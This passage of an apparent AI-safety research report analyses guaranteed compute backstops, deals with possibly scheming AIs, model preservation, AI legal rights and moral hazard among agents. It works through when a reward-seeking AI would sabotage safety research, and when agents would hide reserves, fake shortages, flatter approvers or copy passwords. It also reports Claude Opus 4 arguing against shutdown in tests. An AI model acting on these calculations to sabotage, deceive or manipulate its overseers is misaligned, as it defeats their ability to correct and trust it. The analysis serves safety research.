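The threshold applies only if all of the AI's unwanted preferences take few resources to satisfy. An AI with a goal that no finite supply satisfies could accept what developers offer and keep looking for a way to gain control. Mallen also expects a vastly superhuman AI to be too sure of gaining control for the offer to matter, and warns that a weaker one might wrongly think it could succeed. The AI might also doubt the promise, especially if its developers were about to stop depending on its trust.

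Satisfying only part of what an AI wants could make it more dangerous. Suppose reward makes up 90 percent of what an AI cares about, and the other 10 percent is an ambitious goal that its developers would oppose. It can do a piece of safety research well and earn a reward of 0.7, or quietly sabotage the research, which earns 0.6 but raises its chance of reaching the ambitious goal by 20 percentage points. Good work is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the AI and sabotage is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so it does the research well.

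Now suppose developers guarantee the AI a reward of 0.99 unless they catch it misbehaving. Good work no longer earns it anything extra, so its ambitious goal determines what it does. It will sabotage the research if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below about 2 percent. Mallen uses the same 90–10 split to argue that such an AI would act almost entirely on its ambitious goal, though the risk of getting caught would deter it far more than it would deter an AI with only that goal.

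For this reason, Mallen thinks the method best suits fairly early systems that can't yet take control and whose main fault is reward-seeking. Developers would first need good evidence that no worse problem was behind the reward-seeking.

Developers would also need to know what the AI wants, which Mallen considers the biggest obstacle. In a small trial, Mallen showed Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of the proposal and asked it how the Stamp Act contributed to the American Revolution. The model could choose either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

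In one run, the model chose the donation but doubted that it had stable preferences. This choice reveals little, because Mallen had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble. After Mallen corrected the mistake, the model refused to choose and denied having hidden preferences of this kind. A summary of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", which Mallen took as a sign that it considered such preferences unwelcome. Two conversations can't settle whether the model has no such preferences, doesn't know about them or won't admit to them. The model also had nothing to gain by misbehaving in either conversation, so its behaviour couldn't contradict its answers.

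Developers might avoid having to guess what a model wants by training in a preference that they know how to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that if flawed training is going to make a model seek reward, developers should steer it towards a harmless version of that desire, which they could then satisfy whenever the model is in use. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports that this can reduce cheating in later use even when training has rewarded cheating. However, models that skipped a preparatory stage of training cheated as much afterwards as they had in training.

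### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so by keeping them Anthropic could run a model again after replacing it. The promise also covers future models that the company uses significantly but never releases.

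Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences it has about later models, but the company did not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a guide for those users.

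Anthropic gave four reasons for the policy. Some users value a particular model, researchers can learn from old ones, and models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which the company called the most speculative reason. The fourth is safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical methods but sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option.

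The promise to store a model's weights protects against deletion but not against a shortage of resources. Like any backup that an operator holds, the stored weights could make a model's own copies unnecessary, but they offer little to a model whose goal is to keep running. The promise also doesn't address replacement by a model with different values, which was one of the things Opus 4 seemed to object to most in those tests.

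Anthropic has promised to keep a model's weights whether or not the model sabotaged the company's work, so the promise can't reward cooperation. It may also not last. A model that put Anthropic's chance of closing at 2 percent a year would put the chance that the promise still binds anyone after 20 years at only about 67 percent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic for going further than any other AI lab he knew of, but wanted it to find ways to keep old models accessible. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it accessible. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access. Opus 3 had also asked for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months.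 Staff review the essays but don't edit them.

Anthropic has not promised other models the same treatment, because the cost of keeping models available rises with each one. It still retires models regularly. Its *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with context anxiety, as retired on 30 November 2026, and gives Claude Opus 4.5 a retirement date of 22 January 2027. Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights still stands, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

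### Making deals with AIs that may be misaligned

An AI that secretly works against its developers might still be willing to help them in exchange for something it wants. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers AIs that have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI has little to lose by making a deal, because it can expect its developers to replace it with a more capable model that may not share its goals.

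Under one proposal, developers would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI might demonstrate its misalignment, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. Once developers had verified its help, the AI could direct some of the money to harmless purposes. The foundation would keep most of the money invested until people had tools that could establish whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

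How much developers would have to promise an AI depends on what it wants and how far it trusts the offer. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of getting everything it wants by scheming and sees a 10 percent chance that people will keep their promise. If it values each additional unit of resources equally, they would have to promise it more than a tenth of everything. But if a thousandth of everything would leave it 90 percent satisfied, a promise of that much has an expected value of 9 percent of full satisfaction, compared with 1 percent from scheming. Stastny and colleagues note that developers can make up for a lack of trust by offering more, but only up to a point, because an implausibly large offer is hard to believe.

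*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) argues that credibility may not be the only serious obstacle to deals with AIs. A company can't promise an AI a share of the future on behalf of humanity. If AI improves quickly, developers may have only a short time between models they can control without a deal and models too powerful to accept one. People may also be unable to check whether the AI is keeping its promises.

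An AI that has been paid might still reasonably fear losing the money, because it has no legal right to property. The *Taxonomy* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, with payments that the AI can verify and nobody can take back. Such a deal could buy evidence of misalignment that developers can check immediately, but not a promise never to seize control.

A deal of this kind rewards an AI for cooperating, and a generous guarantee could make it harder to arrange. If developers already satisfy, unconditionally, the preferences that take few resources to satisfy, they have less to offer in exchange for the AI's help. Mallen's proposal avoids part of this problem by withholding the reward from an AI that gets caught. But someone who wanted to reduce stockpiling with a dependable guarantee might have to give up some bargaining power.

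### Making promises believable

Trust is hard to establish partly because researchers routinely lie to AI models. They invent emergencies, employers and opportunities to misbehave to see how a model reacts. If a model receives 99 fake offers for every real one and can't tell them apart, it should give each offer a 1 percent chance of being real. Cutting the fake offers from 99 to one would raise that chance to 50 percent.

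Finnveden (2025), in *Being honest with AIs*, suggests three policies for AI companies. They would stop faking the kinds of deals they might one day want to make sincerely. They would also choose a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present, except in pretraining data. Software would remove the string from ordinary users' messages so that users couldn't misuse it. Lastly, companies would try to compensate AIs that had harmed their own interests by helping people, especially if those AIs had been deceived.

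Some past experiments would have met this standard better than others. Finnveden praises the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for keeping the main promises he made when he offered Claude a deal in exchange for revealing its objections to its training. But the same experiment gave Claude false information about how Anthropic trained it. In another study, researchers offered a model a deal and did not honor it even when the model confessed, which Finnveden recommends against repeating.

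Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. Only designated staff could use the honesty markers, and the company would log each use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every three months. The company would also save model weights and records of experiments so that it could pay compensation later. The draft does not firmly commit the company to paying it, because the details are unsettled.

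The draft acknowledges that a model might suspect the honesty policy is itself part of an experiment. To address this, it proposes creating public discussion and internal records that would be hard to fake, and including them in the model's training data. A commenter on *Being honest with AIs* objected that when the stakes are high, good faith isn't enough and people need a contract with real penalties. Finnveden also accepts that compensation would have limits, since no company could give an AI 80 percent of the world's resources in return for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world.

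Honesty can make a backstop more reliable, but it isn't one itself because it supplies no resources. If an honesty policy raised an AI's belief in its developers from 50 to 90 percent, Mallen's threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.89 without a larger payment. Compensation is closer to insurance, but it covers the harm an AI suffers by helping people, not the risk of running out of compute.

### Giving AIs legal rights

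Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go much further and propose letting highly capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and an AI that expects this has reason to resist. Each side may then do best by striking first, even though both would be better off at peace.

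A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this problem, they argue, because it helps the AI only by making people worse off. The AI would expect people to withdraw the right once keeping it became a burden. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a continuing reason to protect it. For example, people might provide computing power in exchange for a cure for cancer.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the case for peace with a conflict that each side has an even chance of winning but that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. By fighting, each side would get 40 percent of the original resources on average, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

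One objection is that AIs could use their rights to build up enough wealth to overpower people. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it gained more from war than from trade. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving some work to them and using its own time for more valuable work. Salib and Goldstein would also withdraw legal protection from AIs that used their wealth to become more dangerous to people.

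Even without war, people could end up much worse off as AIs grew richer. Suppose wealth raised the AIs' chance of winning the same conflict to 80 percent. The AIs could then expect to get 64 percent of all resources by fighting, and people could expect 16 percent. The two sides could still agree on a peaceful division, but the AIs would accept no less than 64 percent, leaving people with at most 36 percent. So even if trade prevented war, people might not keep the share they have now.

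Unlike a backstop, which makes a private reserve less necessary, property rights make one legal and easier to build by giving an AI independent wealth. An AI that owned more might have less need to take resources illegally, but it could also keep accumulating them for direct use or independence. Mallen presents satiation as more cautious than property rights because it doesn't give ambitious AIs the right to outcompete people in the economy.

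Contract rights could make a promise of backup compute more reliable. If an agent had a narrow right to enforce such a promise, perhaps through a human trustee, it could ask a court to hold its provider to it. The agent would receive only the compute it was short of, and it wouldn't need the right to own anything else.

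## What else a guarantee changes: overuse, hidden reserves and influence over the provider

An agent that can always get more compute has less reason to keep a reserve, but also less reason to avoid running short. Economists call this second effect moral hazard, in which an insured party takes more risk or uses more resources because someone else bears the cost.

### Waste and risk

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described this problem in firms that expect the state to cover their losses. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) calls such a firm's budget soft. The more confident the firm is that someone else will pay for its overspending, the softer its budget. The help may come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. Firms with soft budgets give less attention to prices and become less efficient.

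The probability in Kornai's definition is almost the same as the reliability of a backstop, so a long record of kept promises should reduce an agent's precautionary reserve but also softens the agent's budget constraint.

Suppose an agent gets logarithmic benefits from compute and would use 60 units if it had to pay the whole bill itself. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its provider will pay the whole bill, each unit costs it half as much on average, so it uses 120. At 90 percent it uses 600, and if it is certain the provider will pay, it never has a reason to stop. An agent that needs exactly 60 units to finish one job would use 60 in every case.

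A guarantee can also lead an agent to choose riskier methods. Suppose an agent has an allowance of 60 units and tries to use as little of it as possible. A careful method always takes 50 units. A quick method takes 30 units in 60 percent of cases and 100 in the rest, for an average of 58. If the provider supplies everything above 60, the quick method takes an average of only 42 units from the agent's allowance and 16 from the provider, so the agent chooses it.

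Insurance doesn't always make people careless, though. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, from self-protection, which reduces the chance of one. An AI agent that checks its code before a long run is practising self-protection. Insurance replaces self-insurance because both provide resources after something goes wrong, but it can either increase or reduce self-protection. The effect depends on whether insurers monitor people's precautions and reward them with lower premiums, according to a passage by Isaac Ehrlich and Yong Yin quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*

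Suppose the agent with logarithmic utility can take a precaution that cuts its chance of receiving only 20 units, instead of 100, from 50 to 40 percent. The precaution uses up a fixed number of units whether the agent receives 20 or 100. The table shows whether the agent takes the precaution for two different values of that number.

| Cost of the precaution | No insurance | Free top-up to 60 | Fair insurance, priced by risk |
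|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 units | No | No | Yes |

When the precaution uses 5 units, the free top-up makes the agent less careful, because a bad outcome hurts it less. When the precaution uses 7 units, insurance makes the agent more careful. Without insurance, taking the precaution could leave it with only 13 units, which is too great a risk. With fair insurance, it is sure of 60 units without the precaution and 61 with it (68 minus the 7 used). A provider that wants careful agents should therefore charge them less when they take precautions, which it can do only if it can see the precautions.

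### Draining a shared reserve

Moral hazard becomes more complicated when several agents share a supply, because each agent's use leaves less for the others. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model managed households that both produce and use electricity. Each household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 at night, 3 of which it could go without. It could store energy in its own battery and request the rest from a shared reserve, which started with 30 kWh and could hold 60. An expensive utility supply covered any remaining shortfall.

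The instructions told each agent to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. They warned that draining the reserve would reduce its future capacity, but they didn't tell them to protect it or cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate, and they didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

Each day the reserve gained:

r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the refill rate. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and doesn't refill at all when it is empty. If the agents saved all their spare energy and cut nothing, together they would need 11 kWh from the reserve every night.

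Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the refill rate and ran each model ten times at each rate. They measured how far the reserve fell below half full on average, on a scale from 0 (never below half) to 1 (always empty).

| Fastest possible refill per day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
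| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At the slowest refill rate, 29 of the 30 runs had at least one night that ended with the reserve effectively empty. This hurt the agents later, since more than 93 percent of the expensive utility energy came in the second half of the runs.

They could have avoided this quite easily, since even at the slowest rate, each household needed to give up only about half a kilowatt-hour a night to keep the reserve near half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but would drain it at 90 percent. The agents therefore behaved like impatient households, although poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refilled could produce the same pattern. Making the models reason for longer reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't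 help the other two.

The agents also didn't overuse the reserve when it refilled quickly, but the rules gave them little chance to, because an agent could request only what it still needed that night after using its own battery. In the power-grid game, by contrast, some models took far more power than they could use.

This experiment doesn't show whether a guarantee causes overuse, because the utility supply, a kind of backstop, was available in every condition. Researchers could test this by removing the supply in some runs and making it free in others. The results may not carry over directly to compute, because leaving a processor idle today doesn't create more processor time tomorrow. A shared budget that has to last a month is a closer match.

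Agents can also use too little of a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups that failed to take advantage of new capacity even when they had evidence of it. A provider can't assume that accurate information about a supply will lead agents to share it well.

### Rules that penalise a reserve

A provider worried about stockpiling might reduce the allowance of any agent that holds unused resources. This is an asset test, and household asset tests have had mixed effects on saving. The rule could discourage an AI agent from keeping a reserve, but the agent could also respond in two less welcome ways.

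A guarantee can lead to needless spending. Suppose each unit left over at the end of the month reduces next month's allowance by one. An agent with 30 units left loses nothing by spending them all on work of almost no value. To the provider, the agent would then appear to have needed its full allowance.

An asset test also gives agents a reason to hide their reserves. Suppose an agent has 40 units and will lose 40 units of help if it declares them. If it has a 20 percent chance of being caught hiding them, and weighs gains and losses equally, only a penalty of more than 200 units will deter it. Hidden reserves are worse for supervisors than declared ones, because supervisors can't count them or take them back. An asset test could therefore reduce the reserves that supervisors can see while making the rest harder to control.

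Language models can already exploit allocation rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents report their preferences under different systems for matching them with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to first choices, agents who misreported their preferences got more desirable partners. Under a more complicated system, misreporting often backfired, perhaps because the agents didn't fully understand the rules. A complicated asset test might therefore be harder to exploit, but it could also lead an agent to give up help or reserves by mistake.

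Asking agents how much compute they need has a similar weakness. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) considers users who overstate their need for scarce resources such as graphics processors. A standard method allocates resources very well when users are honest but badly when they are strategic, because strategic users can predict how their reports will affect what they get.

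Economists disagree about whether help should depend on savings. Koehne and Kuhn (2012) modelled American unemployment insurance in *Should unemployment insurance be asset-tested?* and found that benefits should rise with savings. This works like a higher interest rate, so people save more while they have a job and can spend more when they lose it. The average benefit stays the same, so the change doesn't weaken their overall incentive to look for work. The gain over the best benefits that ignore savings was worth 0.8 percent of consumption after transition costs.

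Koehne and Kuhn (2013) revised the paper and found that benefits should barely depend on savings. The best system replaced only 5 percentage points more of the lost wages for someone with no savings than for the median unemployed person. Adding this asset test improved welfare by less than 0.1 percent of consumption. The test directed money to the people who needed it most but also discouraged saving, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. When they treated savings as fixed, the best benefits fell with savings about eight times as steeply.

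It isn't clear why the two versions disagree. The earlier one assumed much more impatient workers, but it reported similar results with more patient ones, so impatience is probably not the whole explanation. The later version also used different data on savings and left out the social assistance that people received when their benefits ended. At least in these models, small changes in assumptions can determine whether savers should receive more help or slightly less.

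These results don't transfer directly to AI agents, because the government in the model benefits when workers save for themselves, whereas a developer trying to discourage stockpiling wouldn't want to reward agents for holding more. But the 2012 paper's point about honesty is still useful. If help rises with savings, nobody gains by hiding them, and people who exaggerate their savings are probably easier to catch than people who hide them.

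If the provider ignores reserves when deciding how much to give, agents have no reason to hide or exaggerate them. Such a rule is harder to design than it sounds, because even a promise to supply whatever an agent lacks depends on its reserves. An agent that needs 60 units and already has 60 would get nothing. The provider could instead respond to something it can observe directly, such as a cut in the agent's supply, and give the same help regardless of what the agent holds. This would sometimes help agents that could have managed alone.

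Another option is to let agents return unused compute in exchange for a claim on the same amount later, which would replace a private reserve with a promise they could fall back on. But an agent that valued every unit equally and was 90 percent sure the provider would honour the claim would want a claim on about 111 units for every 100 it gave up. Claims would also need an expiry date or a limit, because agents could otherwise stockpile claims instead of compute.

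### A reason to influence the provider

An agent that gives up its reserve depends more on its provider. If it can affect what the provider does, it may have reason to protect, steer or even control the provider, so a guarantee could redirect the agent's efforts to secure resources instead of ending them.

This argument assumes that the agent would do worse without the backstop, can change the provider's decisions or ability to pay, recognises that it can, and expects the gain to outweigh the risk. An agent that acts out of habit or strongly dislikes manipulating people may not meet these conditions.

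The size of the gain depends on how reliable the backstop is. Suppose the task agent needs 60 units for its job and has no reserve. In a bad period, which has a 50 percent chance of occurring, it would be 40 units short and would rely on its provider for them.

| Reliability (q) | Chance of success | Gain from making the backstop certain | Loss if the backstop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 25 points | 25 points |
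| 0.9 | 95% | 5 points | 45 points |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 49.5 points |

When the provider is more reliable, the agent has less reason to seek better terms but more reason to defend the terms it has. An agent with its own reserve of 40 units would gain nothing by doing either.

Some attempts to protect a provider are harmless or helpful, such as warning it about a failing server. But an agent might hide its mistakes so that the provider keeps funding it, flatter the person who approves its requests, or copy that person's password. An agent that relies on human help could have similar reasons to influence the people who answer its questions.

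A provider can sometimes remove an agent's incentive to manipulate it by being hard, though not necessarily impossible, to influence. Suppose the 90 percent reliable backstop is about to end, which would reduce the agent's chance of success from 95 to 50 percent. The agent could try to manipulate the provider into keeping the backstop, but the provider has a 20 percent chance of noticing and cancelling the job. That risk reduces the agent's chance of success by 10 points (20 percent of 50). Successful manipulation would raise it by 45 points, so the agent should try only if it thinks manipulation has more than about a 22 percent chance of working.

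However, if one decision is protected, the agent may try to influence another. If software releases compute whenever an agent is running short, the agent can't gain by flattering an official, but it might gain by faking a shortage. If the software measures shortages accurately, the agent might try to influence whoever can change the software. A provider would have to protect the measurements and the rules as well as the decision to release compute.

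Having more than one provider would also help. With two independent backstops that are each 90 percent reliable, the agent succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. Losing one reduces this to 95 percent, a drop of 4.5 points, compared with 45 points when an agent loses its only provider. The agent therefore has much less reason to defend either one. This works only if the providers are independent, and two companies that rent processors from the same data centre might fail together.

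A guarantee also changes less than the argument implies, because AI agents already depend on their operators for electricity, permissions and the decision to keep them running. An agent might therefore want to influence its operator even without a guarantee. Dependence also helps safety, since people can more easily stop an agent that has no resources of its own. Trying to influence a well-protected provider is probably a poor choice for an agent with one ordinary job, but control of the provider would be valuable to an agent whose goal always benefits from more resources, with or without a guarantee.

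Researchers could test this by giving some agents a backstop and others an equally useful reserve, then letting all of them discover that they can edit the provider's rules. If the argument is right, agents that rely on the backstop should edit the rules more often than agents with a reserve, especially when they learn that the backstop is about to end.

### When many agents rely on one provider

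Relying on a shared provider can reduce the average number of failures but make it much more likely that every agent fails at once. Suppose 100 agents each keep their own reserve, and each reserve independently has a 5 percent chance of failing. On average five agents fail, and there is almost no chance that all 100 do. If they instead rely on one provider with a 1 percent chance of failing, one agent fails on average, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail together. A company may prefer the shared provider for routine work but want separate reserves for agents that run a hospital or a power station.

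A provider can also run out because too many agents need help at once. If each of 100 agents has an independent 10 percent chance of needing 40 extra units, a stock of 640 units will be enough about 98 percent of the time. But if a faulty software update makes every agent run short on the same day, they will need 4,000 units.

Agents running on similar models may be especially likely to request resources at the same time. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studied language-model agents competing for limited capacity. The agents tended to see patterns in short histories of 5 to 10 rounds and draw similar conclusions, which produced sudden surges in demand. Giving them different personalities didn't prevent this.

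Agents that fear a surge may ask for more than they need. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which five agents share a server with a fixed amount of compute each round. Each agent does better by requesting more, but if their total requests pass a threshold, the server cuts everyone's allocation. For example, if the server had 20 units and each agent needed 4, all five could finish, but if each asked for 6 to be safe, their requests would total 30 and they might all get too little. A backstop could prevent these precautionary requests, but only if the provider has compute outside the shared server.

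### Capped and unlimited guarantees

A provider could avoid most shortages by promising an agent unlimited compute, but this might give the agent the resources that people feared it would acquire. An agent with no reserve and the right to draw 10,000 units at any moment is more powerful than one with a private reserve of 40 units. Researchers judging whether a guarantee has made an agent safer should therefore add up what it holds and what it can obtain on demand.

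The agent whose job needs 60 units never lacks more than 40, so a guarantee capped at 40 removes its precautionary motive as fully as an unlimited one. If the job might occasionally need 200 units, the same cap would leave the agent some reason to keep a reserve. The provider could raise the cap to cover the rare case, or have a person approve requests above it. Requiring approval would reduce the risk of waste, but it could also give the agent a reason to try to influence that person.

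A cap would also have helped in the energy experiment. At the slowest refill rate, the reserve could regain at most 9.17 kWh a night. Limiting each household to a quarter of that, or about 2.3 kWh, would have kept total use at or below that maximum. The experiment rationed energy only when requests exceeded what was left in the reserve, which was too late to protect future supply.

Charging for use can reduce waste below the cap. The agent with logarithmic benefits uses 60 units at full price, 120 at half price and 600 at a tenth of the price. With a cap of 100, it would use 100 at either reduced price. A provider would therefore need a fairly high price, or a cap close to what the job requires, to prevent much waste. However, an agent that expects to pay a high price in a bad period has more reason to save for one.

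A cap also has to take effect before the agent spends the money. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, compares several ways to enforce a cap. It found that one widely available program counted the cost of a call to a language model only after the call had finished, so it could block only later calls. An agent running 20 calls at once, each costing 5 units, could overshoot its limit by nearly 100 units before such a program stopped it. Other software estimates the cost in advance and refuses calls that the budget can't cover. This depends on a good estimate, and one version set aside too little for calls that involved tools.

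*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a similar system to protect agents from attackers who try to exhaust their resources. A trusted program outside the agent's control obtains a quote for the tokens each call will need and later records how many it used. It also limits the number of calls and how long they can take. This metering could also support a guarantee, since the provider would know how much each agent had used without relying on the agent's own report.

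Limiting an agent's compute does not stop it from doing serious harm. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that an agent can take a serious risk while using very few tokens. Copying a password may take only a few dozen, so a provider that meters compute would still need separate controls on credentials and permissions.
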